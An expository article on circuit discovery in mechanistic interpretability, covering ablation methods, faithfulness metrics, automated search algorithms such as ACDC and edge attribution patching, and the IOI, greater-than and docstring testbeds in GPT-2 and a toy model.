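# Templated toy tasks as testbeds for circuit discovery methods

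## Circuits, interventions and the two ways of scoring a discovery method

Circuit discovery is a part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. It starts with a trained network and one narrow behaviour, such as a language model continuing a plural subject with "are" rather than "is". The aim is to find the circuit, which is the small set of components and connections that produces the behaviour.

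Researchers found the early circuits in language models by hand. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters. They worked backwards from the output, intervening on the model's parts, and identified a circuit of 26 components in seven classes. From 2023 on, several groups published algorithms that automate the search. The results of these algorithms are hard to check because nobody can look up the true circuit of a trained model.

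Researchers usually test a new discovery method on tasks and models where they already have a circuit to compare its results with. They found some of these circuits by hand, for a few families of fill-in-the-blank prompts generated from fixed templates. Other circuits come from small models whose makers wrote the circuit into the weights or trained it into chosen components. A testbed is a task, a model and a scoring rule that people reuse in this way.

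### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. GPT-2 small does this in twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. These components do not pass their output to one fixed successor. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and each takes the total so far as its input. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write out what this means for layer $i$:

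$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big)$$

Here $y_0$ is the embedding, the vectors representing the input tokens, and $y_j$ is the output of an earlier layer $j$. Because the input of $i$ is a sum, a researcher can change one term without changing the others. Each term corresponds to an edge, the connection that carries the output of $j$ into the input of $i$. Every component has an edge from every earlier component, however many layers lie between them.

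The number of edges depends on how a head's inputs are counted. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give each head three separate inputs: the query and the key, which together set where the head attends, and the value, which sets what it copies from there. Counted this way, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small receive 31,320 edges, the twelve MLPs 1,014 and the final output 157. The total is 32,491, which matches the figure in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). A circuit is a subset of these edges, and no search method can test all 2 to the power of 32,491 subsets.

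The nodes can also be whole layers, which gives a coarser graph, or single neurons, which gives a finer one. Researchers also choose whether to intervene on nodes, edges or paths. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that intervening on a node changes what all later components receive from it, while intervening on an edge changes what one of them receives. Researchers can also intervene on complete paths from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so most automated methods use edges.

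### Clean prompts, corrupted prompts and ablation

In this literature, a task is a set of prompts and a metric, which is a number computed from the model's output that measures how strongly the behaviour appears. The prompts usually come in pairs, one clean and one corrupted. In Hanna and colleagues' example of subject–verb agreement, the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", which a competent model continues with "are", and the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet", which it continues with "is". The metric compares the two verbs.

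The choice of corrupted prompt affects which components an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Their example pairs "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts will locate the components that handle which politician it is, but not those that make the model answer with a country, because they behave the same way on both prompts.

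Researchers test whether a component or an edge matters by ablating it, which means running the model with that one internal signal replaced. Three kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation sets the signal to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary and that later components may depend on the signal's average as a constant offset, so zeroing can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. They also found the results noisy in practice. Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. If a head copies a name to the output, averaging the head's output over prompts with random names removes the specific name but keeps the information that some name comes next.

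Resample ablation replaces a signal's value with the value it has on another prompt, normally the corrupted one. Many papers call this activation patching or an interchange intervention. The network does produce each substituted value on some prompt. Lawrence Chan and colleagues argued in 2022 that zeros and averages, by contrast, take the model too far from activations it could actually have. Conmy and colleagues cite that argument, but they chose resample ablation mainly because more interpretability projects had used it. Some work corrupts the input with random noise instead of a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, advise against noise, partly because noise and word replacement led them to different sets of heads on the same task.

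To test a whole circuit, researchers run the model on the clean prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit at once. With resample ablation, Hanna and colleagues set the input of each node $v$ to

$$\sum_{u \to v} \big(\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, $z'_u$ is the output of $u$ on the corrupted prompt, and $z_u$ is its output in the current run. That last value need not equal the clean one, because $u$ may itself have received partly corrupted input. If every $i_{uv}$ is 1, the formula gives back the ordinary model on the clean prompt. If every one is 0, it gives the model on the corrupted prompt, which counts as the empty circuit.

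### Measuring the output

A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on the prompts of Wang and colleagues, where it has to choose between two names. A difference of that size means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

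Probability difference suits tasks with many right answers. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", Hanna and colleagues add up the probabilities of the endings 42 to 99 and subtract those of 00 to 41.

The third measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole output distribution $P$ of the full model with the distribution $Q$ of the circuit:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

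with the sum over all tokens $t$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it needs no designated right answer.

Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence for automated search because a circuit's logit difference can overshoot the model's as well as fall short. In one early run, the logit difference of the shrinking subgraph ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference over the plain probability of the right answer, since probability can miss components that push against that answer. (A probability that corruption has already brought close to zero has little room left to fall.)

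To compare circuits across tasks, researchers put the metric on a common scale. For a circuit $C$, a full model $G$ and a metric $m$, the normalised faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. Take the agreement task with made-up numbers, and let $m$ be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The full model scores 3. With every edge corrupted, the model computes what it would for "The key on the cabinet" and scores −2. A circuit that scores 2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8, which means that it recovers 80% of the gap between the corrupted model and the intact one.

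Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the example, a circuit that scores 4 has a faithfulness of 1.2. A circuit can score higher than the full model if it leaves out components that lower the logit of the right answer, such as the two Negative Name Mover Heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. A circuit that keeps such components but loses helpful ones may score below the empty circuit. If it scores −3 in the example, its faithfulness is −0.2. The ratio is also unstable when the full and the empty model score nearly the same, because the denominator is then close to zero.

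Earlier papers used simpler versions. Wang and colleagues found that their circuit scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, and reported that it achieves 87% of the model's performance. Their reference prompts replace the names with three unrelated ones, so an empty circuit should score near zero, and subtracting that score would probably have changed little.

Whether a faithfulness of 1.2 is better or worse than 1 depends on what the circuit is for, and the literature has been imprecise about this. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) distinguish two aims that had both been called faithfulness. Some researchers want to find the components that help the model do the task, so a higher score is better. Others want to recover the model's whole algorithm, so they look for every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones, and the ideal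 score is exactly 1.

The benchmark therefore has two scores, both averaged over circuits of many sizes. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and the second is the area between that curve and the line at 1. The two scores can differ widely. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task on this benchmark in which the top entry for GPT-2 small on the two-name task reached 2.43 on the first score. On average, its circuits more than doubled the full model's margin over the empty circuit. This is a good result if the goal is to find a high-performing subnetwork, but a strange one if the circuits are meant to describe GPT-2.

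### How the search methods work

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, imitates what researchers had been doing by hand. It runs as follows.

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$, run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all its internal signals. Start with $H$, the current subgraph, equal to the full graph.
2. Go through the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
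3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Cut the edge provisionally by substituting its corrupted value, and measure how much this raises the KL divergence between the full model and $H$. If $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \| H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \| H) < \tau$, the edge stays out for good. Otherwise it goes back in.
4. Stop when no nodes remain. Whatever is left of $H$ is the circuit.

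A larger $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. The procedure is greedy: it tests each edge with the earlier cuts in place and never revisits a decision. If two edges carry the same information and either would be enough, ACDC cuts the first one it tests, because the second still supplies that information, and then keeps the second. The order of testing therefore determines which edge ends up in the circuit, and Conmy and colleagues found a case in which the order affected their results.

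Wang and colleagues found this sort of redundancy when they ablated all the heads that copy the right name to the output. Other heads took over the job, and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. ACDC's other drawback is the amount of compute it needs, since each edge it tests requires a run of the model. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small.

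Subnetwork Probing replaces the edge-by-edge decisions with training. Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush devised it in 2021 to find the part of a network that holds a given kind of linguistic information, and Conmy and colleagues adapted it for circuit discovery. Each component gets a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 the component's output is the clean one, at 0 it is the corrupted one, and in between it is a blend. With the model's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the KL divergence from the full model low, while a penalty with weight $\lambda$ pushes the masks towards 0. Each mask is then rounded to 0 or 1. Because the masks apply to components, the adapted method counts every edge between two surviving components as part of the circuit, which can include edges that do nothing.

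Bhaskar and colleagues removed that limitation in Edge Pruning, which puts a mask on each edge. During training, $i_{uv}$ in the formula for testing a circuit can take any value from 0 to 1. The method searches for the circuit that minimises the divergence from the full model subject to a required sparsity. Because it trains all the masks at once, it can take interactions between edges into account. It uses more memory, however, because each component receives its own blend of the earlier outputs, so the model has to store those outputs separately instead of keeping one running total.

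Head importance pruning (HISP, for Head Importance Score for Pruning) is much cheaper. It began as a way to shrink models: Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig used it in 2019 to decide which attention heads a network could lose. In the version of Conmy and colleagues, the importance of a component $C$ over $n$ prompt pairs is

$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\big(C(x_i) - C(x'_i)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|$$

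where $C(x_i)$ and $C(x'_i)$ are the component's outputs on the clean and the corrupted prompt and $F$ is the metric. The first factor is how far the output would move under ablation. The second, the gradient, is how sensitive the metric is to a small movement. The method keeps the $k$ components with the highest scores, again with all the edges between them.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, start from the quantity that patching measures, the change in a loss $L$ when one edge takes its corrupted value, and replace it with a first-order Taylor approximation. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

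$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

with $s$ the clean prompt and $\nabla_v L(s)$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. Corrupting the edge shifts that input by $z'_u - z_u$. If the loss were a linear function of the input, the formula would be exact. Its attraction is speed: two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores of all edges at once, after which the method keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

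The loss is not linear, and Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores only weakly matched the true effects of patching on a task of completing Python documentation, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. Scoring each edge separately also makes the redundancy problem worse. When either of two edges is enough for the task, corrupting one alone changes nothing, so even exact patching gives both a low score and can discard both, while ACDC would have kept one.

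A more specific problem is that EAP gives an edge a score of zero if the loss is flat at the clean prompt, however much the loss would change further from that point. With KL divergence as the loss, this happens to every edge. The clean run's output is compared with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and all gradients vanish. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task metrics such as logit difference, but those metrics can also be flat in places.

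EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues proposed, takes the gradient at several points between the corrupted input and the clean one and averages:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_v$ is the input of $v$, and $m$ is the number of steps, not the metric. Five steps were enough.

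A toy example shows how EAP-IG improves on EAP. Suppose the loss is $\max(0, 1 - x)$, with $x = 2$ on the clean prompt and $x = 0$ on the corrupted one, so corruption raises the loss from 0 to 1. EAP uses the gradient at $x = 2$, which is 0, so it scores the edge 0. If $x$ changes linearly with the interpolated input, EAP-IG with five steps takes gradients at $x = 0.4$, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is −1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so it averages −0.4 and the score is (0 − 2) × (−0.4) = 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

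In real models the improvement is less clear. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores correlate better with true patching effects than EAP's do, but its total error is not consistently smaller. It does seem to rank the few dozen most important edges correctly.

Turning a list of scores into a circuit is a separate step that can itself go wrong. Hanna and colleagues delete any component left with no incoming or no outgoing edges, because it can't carry any clean signal from input to output. On subject–verb agreement, this pruning left nothing of the 100- and 200-edge EAP circuits, because EAP had undervalued the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, on which much else depends.

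Newer work has mostly refined these two stages. In the 2025 entries that Arad and colleagues describe, one team averaged the scores of several EAP variants and started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores. Another discarded edges whose scores changed sign between resamples of the prompts, then chose the final set of edges by integer programming.

### Agreement with an answer, or faithfulness without one

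All these methods return either a subgraph or a ranking of edges from which one can extract subgraphs of any size. There are two ways to grade this output.

The first way needs a reference circuit, which people found by hand or built into the model. It treats discovery as classifying each edge as inside or outside the reference circuit, and summarizes the results as a recovery score, usually the area under the ROC curve (1 for a perfect ranking, about 0.5 for a random one). The second way needs only the model. It ablates everything outside the proposed circuit and measures faithfulness, using the ratio above or KL divergence. It also has to account for the circuit's size, because the complete model would be perfectly faithful without explaining anything.

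The two scores can disagree. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them to do the task. A method that returns just one gets a perfect faithfulness score but misses half the edges of a reference circuit that includes both. A subgraph can also match nearly all of a reference circuit and still fail at the task because it lacks one indispensable edge, such as the one into the first MLP. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap with a known circuit cannot replace testing for faithfulness.

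Both scores also depend on human choices. A recovery score measures agreement with a reference circuit found by hand, and Conmy and colleagues, who introduced this way of scoring, warn that these circuits probably contain superfluous edges and miss important ones. Faithfulness needs no reference circuit, but it is measured on particular prompts with a particular ablation, and Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines the task.

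A method could therefore score well on either measure because it has found the mechanism that produces the model's behaviour, or because its output suits one sentence template, one kind of ablation or the circuit that one research team identified earlier. How far can researchers tell which explanation is right from a high score on these testbeds?

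## Indirect objects, greater-than and docstrings: the three templated tasks

Much of this literature uses as reference answers three circuits that researchers found by hand between late 2022 and the spring of 2023. The three tasks are naming the recipient in a sentence about two people, completing a span of years, and supplying the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. Conmy and colleagues then used all three circuits to score automated methods. The value of a good score depends on what the prompts vary and on how sure the original researchers were of their circuits, and they were less sure than the later use of their work suggests.

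### Indirect object identification

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). Wang and colleagues label the subject's two occurrences S1 and S2, and the last token of the prompt END. They chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and because a simple procedure solves it, which is to collect the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

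The indirect-object prompts come from 15 templates. In most of them, two people go somewhere together and one gives the other an object. In two, the pair have a long argument and one says something to the other. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every name, place and object is one token long. Each template comes in two orders. In the ABBA order the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John … John … Mary"), and in the BABA order the subject does ("John and Mary … John … Mary"). The templates, orders and names together allow 15 × 2 × 100 × 99 = 297,000 prompts, before the places and objects vary.

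The corrupted prompts keep the template but use three different names, so there is no single right answer, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues call this the ABC distribution. For mean ablation they average over ABC prompts, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit uses. They compute the averages separately for each template, since the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

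The metric is the logit difference between the two names. GPT-2 small gives the indirect object the higher logit in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. Its average probability for that name is only 49%, because much of the rest goes to words that are neither name.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching. It replaces a head's output with its value on an ABC prompt, but only along the direct route to a chosen receiver, such as the logits or the query of a later head. All other heads keep their clean values, so the measured change cannot come through them. The researchers looked for the heads with the largest effect on the logits, then for the heads that feed into those, and so on.

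On the example prompt, the main part of the circuit works as follows. (Heads are numbered by layer and then by position within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.)

1. At the second "John", the Duplicate Token Heads (0.1, 3.0 and, less cleanly, 0.10) attend to the first "John". They write a signal that the current token has occurred before, and where.
2. A second route delivers the same signal. At "went", the word after the first "John", the Previous Token Heads (2.2 and 4.11) record that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", the Induction Heads (5.5, 6.9 and two weaker ones, 5.8 and 5.9) attend to the position that carries this record. Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, which here would mean predicting "went". In this circuit their output instead marks the place of the first "John".
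3. At END, the S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and carry the signal to the end of the sentence. There it enters the queries of the Name Mover Heads and lowers their attention to both occurrences of "John".
4. The Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to. With "John" suppressed, most of their attention falls on "Mary", so they raise the logit of "Mary".

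The signal in step 3 has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Using random names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the name but inverting the position signal lowered it to −0.99. Inverting both gave −3.16, so the logit for "John" exceeded that for "Mary" by almost as much as it had originally trailed it. The circuit thus avoids the repeated name mainly by using its position in the sentence, and less by using its identity.

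The circuit also contains two Negative Name Mover Heads (10.7 and 11.10), which attend to names as the Name Movers do but lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the training loss when a prediction is wrong. Ablating all three Name Movers barely hurt performance because eight Backup Name Mover Heads, which normally contribute little, then move the name to the output. One of the negative heads, 10.7, also begins to help. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, encouraged this redundancy, but they did not test this.

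Of the eight backup heads, four resemble ordinary Name Movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the subject. The researchers chose them by a cut-off on effect size after the ablation, and they call the choice arbitrary. The eight make up almost a third of the circuit's 26 heads.

### How well the IOI circuit passed its own tests

Wang and colleagues measured a circuit's faithfulness by mean-ablating everything outside it and comparing the average logit difference with that of the whole model. Their 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 87%, with a logit difference 0.46 away from the model's. They also tried a 13-head circuit that left out the backup and negative heads and some of the weaker members of other classes. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so judged on faithfulness alone, half the heads could be removed.

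They therefore set two more criteria. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to react alike to damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the model has a spare mechanism that the circuit lacks, removing the right $K$ will cripple the circuit and leave the model working. No one can test all subsets of 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences for the 26-head circuit and much larger ones for the 13-head circuit, which is the best evidence that the extra heads belong. The third way was a greedy search for the worst subsets. It found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, and both circuits did about equally badly. The damaging subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say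 what the circuit was missing.

Minimality asks whether each head $v$ is needed. There should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Every head passed, though "large" is generous for some of them. The lowest values were about 1% of the model's logit difference. Two backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, changed the logit difference by only 0.04 each, and only after the researchers had also removed the other name movers and the negative heads.

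The most obvious gap is the MLPs. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads because only heads can move information between positions, and they treated the MLPs as part of the direct path between heads. Ablating any one of the MLPs after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these together turned the logit difference negative, to −1.1. They say they do not understand the role of the MLPs, the role of the layer norms (which rescale the signals between components), or the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition Heads. They also say they skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time.

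### Greater-than

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses a task in which the MLPs matter. The template is "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", and the model should continue with a two-digit number larger than YY. Later papers often shorten the wording; Conmy and colleagues use "The war lasted from 1517 to 15".

The noun comes from a pool of 120 words for things that can last, such as "siege", "marriage" and "voyage". The century XX ranges from 11 to 17 and the start year YY from 02 to 98. GPT-2's tokenizer forced some of these limits. It encodes frequent strings as single tokens, including "1700" and many years of the 20th century, so in ordinary text the model never receives "17" followed by a separate "00". The researchers excluded all such single-token years. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining start year of each century,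 so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong ending.

The main metric is the probability difference, the summed probability of the right endings minus that of the wrong ones. A model could score 1 by answering 99 regardless of the start year. A second metric, cutoff sharpness, guards against this by measuring the jump in probability across the start year, $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the ending $y$. On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small has a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%.

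The corrupted prompts change only YY, which becomes 01. The model still treats the sentence as a span of years, but almost every ending is now valid. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 1732 will instead raise the probability of years after 1701, including 1702 to 1732, which should stay low for the original prompt.

Path patching with these prompts suggested that the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 are the main direct influences on the output. An MLP at the end of the sentence has no access to earlier tokens, so it relies on seven heads in layers 5 to 9, which attend from the last position to YY, for the start year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien examined the output of these heads with the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the model's final matrix to show which tokens it would promote. The heads promote YY more than any other token.

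The MLPs then turn a single year into a range. The logit lens shows that MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years above YY. MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them, which limits how long the event lasts. MLP 8 works mostly through later MLPs. Corrupting its direct contribution to the output lowers performance by 14%, while corrupting its contribution to the later MLPs lowers it by 39%.

No single neuron in MLP 10 can compute the comparison, because each neuron adds a fixed pattern over the output years and can only scale it, while the correct pattern changes shape with YY. The summed contributions of the ten most important of the layer's 3,072 neurons roughly match the correct shape.

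The probability difference is 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, when everything outside the circuit runs on the 01 prompts. It falls to −36.6% in the reverse test, where the circuit runs on the 01 prompts and the rest of the model runs on clean ones. An extended circuit that goes back to the input tokens through MLPs 0 to 3 and three layer-0 heads reaches 71.5%.

It is still unclear how the MLPs make the comparison. The start years lie in order along a curve inside the model, which looks like a structure that would support arithmetic, but removing the dimensions in which the researchers saw this order hardly affected performance. Erasing all the year information that a linear method could read from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%. Hanna, Liu and Variengien conclude that they cannot tell from their evidence whether the model has a general sense of number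 or a lookup table of years. They add that the model, the dataset and the phenomenon are all small.

### Docstrings

The third task comes from a forum post by Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. Their model is a toy trained by Neel Nanda on natural language and Python code, with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They found the behaviour by scanning code for places where this model did much better than a similar one with three layers. A Python docstring is a block of text inside a function that documents it, and one common style lists the arguments in order, each after the marker ":param". A prompt in their format looks like this:

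```
def f(self, load, port, size, mode, files, last):
    """river paper theory
    :param size: green method
    :param mode: table winter
    :param
```

The right continuation is "files", the argument that follows "mode" in the first line. The argument names and the descriptions are random words.

In the first version of the task, the function definition contained only the arguments that the docstring listed, in the same order, and the model was right about 75% of the time. Heimersheim and Janiak identified at least three ways to solve this version. The model could find the previous line's argument in the definition and take the next one. It could count lines and give the third argument on the third line. It could also rule out names that had already occurred twice and prefer the earliest of the rest. They were fairly certain that the model used the first two methods.

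To isolate the first method, they added arguments to the definition. In the example above, counting lines now gives "size" and discarding repeated names gives "load", so only the first method gives "files". This made the prompts stranger, and the model's accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 17% for chance.

The metric is the logit of the correct argument name minus the highest logit of any other argument name, including the names in the corrupted prompts. This is stricter than the IOI metric, which subtracts the logit of a single fixed name, and the full model averages only 0.5. One kind of corrupted prompt replaces the answer in the definition with a random word, another replaces the other arguments in the definition, and a third replaces the argument names in the docstring. Each removes one piece of information, so the experimenters could trace that piece through the model.

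In the example, the model has to match "mode" in the docstring to "mode" in the definition and then move to the next argument. Most of the computation happens in two branches that meet in the last layer.

In the definition, head 1.4 copies information about "mode" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from the comma to "files". The position of "files" then carries the information that "mode" came just before. In the docstring, head 0.2 records at "mode" that the preceding token was "param". At the final "param", head 1.4 acts as an induction head, attending to the word that followed an earlier "param" and bringing "mode" to the end of the prompt. Heads 3.0 and 3.6, the Argument Mover Heads, match this against the information stored at each argument in the definition. They attend to all the arguments, but about twice as strongly to "files", which they copy to the output.

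Head 1.4 therefore has two functions at different positions. Three other heads support it and the Argument Movers. Head 0.4 supplies the positional information that makes 1.4 attend more to the latest docstring line than to the one above. Head 0.5 mostly transforms the embedding of the current token, and 1.2 reduces the Argument Movers' attention to names in the docstring.

With only these eight heads intact and the rest resample-ablated, the model picks the right name 42% of the time. Adding three more heads brings it to 58%, slightly above the full model. Removing two heads that seem to hurt performance raises the full model's accuracy to 72%. Heimersheim and Janiak believed they had found the core of the mechanism, but said the circuit recovers at most about half of the model's performance. They tested a list of heads, not the connections between them, because they lacked software for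 editing individual connections.

### From diagrams to lists of edges

The three studies describe their circuits in diagrams and prose, whereas a recovery score requires a set of edges. They tested the IOI circuit by mean ablation of heads at particular token positions, the greater-than circuit by path patching, and the docstring circuit by resample ablation of whole heads. Conmy and colleagues had to convert the descriptions into sets of edges, which involved several decisions.

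For IOI, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in another wherever Wang and colleagues' diagram links the two classes. They also added all the MLPs and their connections to these heads, although the original work had left the MLPs unexplained. For greater-than, the published circuit includes every earlier connection into the queries of the middle-layer heads. Those would have made up more than half the edges, so they kept only the ones from the early MLPs as a compromise. For docstrings, they reconstructed the edges that Heimersheim and Janiak had thought most important but could not test. The reconstructed graph does not separate token positions, so the two roles of head 1.4 merge into one node.

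They then measured how well these edge lists perform the tasks:

| | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges in the reference circuit | 1,041 | 262 | 37 |
| Metric | Logit difference | Probability difference | Logit difference |
| Full model | 4.11 | 84% | 0.48 |
| Reference circuit | 3.24 | 72% | −1.6 |
| KL divergence from the model | 0.44 | 0.078 | 1.1 |

The full model's IOI score differs from the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported, presumably because Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template. In the docstring column, when only the 37 reference edges are intact, some wrong argument name on average gets a higher logit than the right one. Keeping all 464 connections among the eight heads raises the score to −0.62, which is still negative. A method that recovered the docstring reference circuit exactly would therefore return a circuit that fails the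 task on the task's own metric.

### What the templates make possible, and what they hide

Hanna, Liu and Variengien advise anyone studying a new behaviour in the same way to choose a task that has clearly separated right and wrong answers, needs only one run of the model, and is within the model's ability. Each corrupted prompt should have the same length as its clean partner, differ from it by only one or two tokens, and call for a different answer to the same sort of question. Natural text rarely contains such pairs, but a template can generate many of them. Templated tasks still appeal to researchers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of why GPT-2 small gets some IOI prompts wrong, uses the task because its answer is a single token, its template varies in controlled ways, and known circuits are available for comparison.

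Researchers use narrow templates to try to isolate one algorithm. On a broad task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, a model might use different circuits for different questions, and an average over all of them would describe none. But even with a narrow template, a model can reach the correct answers in more than one way. The docstring model apparently had two methods for the first version of its task, and the researchers had to change the prompts to separate them. IOI can also be solved with far fewer than the 26 heads in GPT-2's circuit. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports that a one-layer model with two heads, trained only on this task, solved it perfectly. A circuit can therefore compute the right answer on every prompt from a template without being the one GPT-2 uses.

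Matched token positions make the ablations clean. If every name is one token long, the second "John" sits in the same place in every prompt from a template, so a researcher can average a head's output there, or swap in its value from another prompt, without mixing up grammatical roles. But as with patching in general, the experiment misses whatever stays the same across the prompts, which here is the model's expectation of a name in IOI, a year in greater-than and an argument name in docstrings. The prompts also don't exercise components that handle names of several tokens.

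The docstring circuit is a concrete example of this blind spot. Head 0.2 passes on the information that the preceding token is "param", and head 0.4 passes on position. Neither differs between clean and corrupted prompts, so replacing the heads' outputs with the corrupted ones changes almost nothing, and the standard patching experiments missed both heads. Heimersheim and Janiak found head 0.2 with an extra experiment that replaced "param" itself, and head 0.4 by asking how head 1.4 could distinguish the two docstring lines. They consider both heads essential. Conmy and colleagues left both out of the reference circuit because they judged them irrelevant on these prompts. Both decisions are sensible, since the first concerns how the model completes docstrings and the second concerns how it distinguishes one docstring from another of the same format.

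The choice of replacement words matters too. Heimersheim and Janiak once replaced "param" with "arg", assuming the two were equivalent, and got confusing results because the model treats "param" specially.

Single-token answers let researchers score a prompt from one set of logits, but they also confine greater-than to years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens. The usual metrics also compare only a few of the possible answers. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of IOI prompts, yet *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* puts its accuracy at about 80%. The second figure is probably lower because it requires the right name to outrank every other token. A circuit that ranks "Mary" above "John" but "the" above both would do well on logit difference. The probability difference used for greater-than is somewhat better, since probability assigned to irrelevant tokens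 lowers the score.

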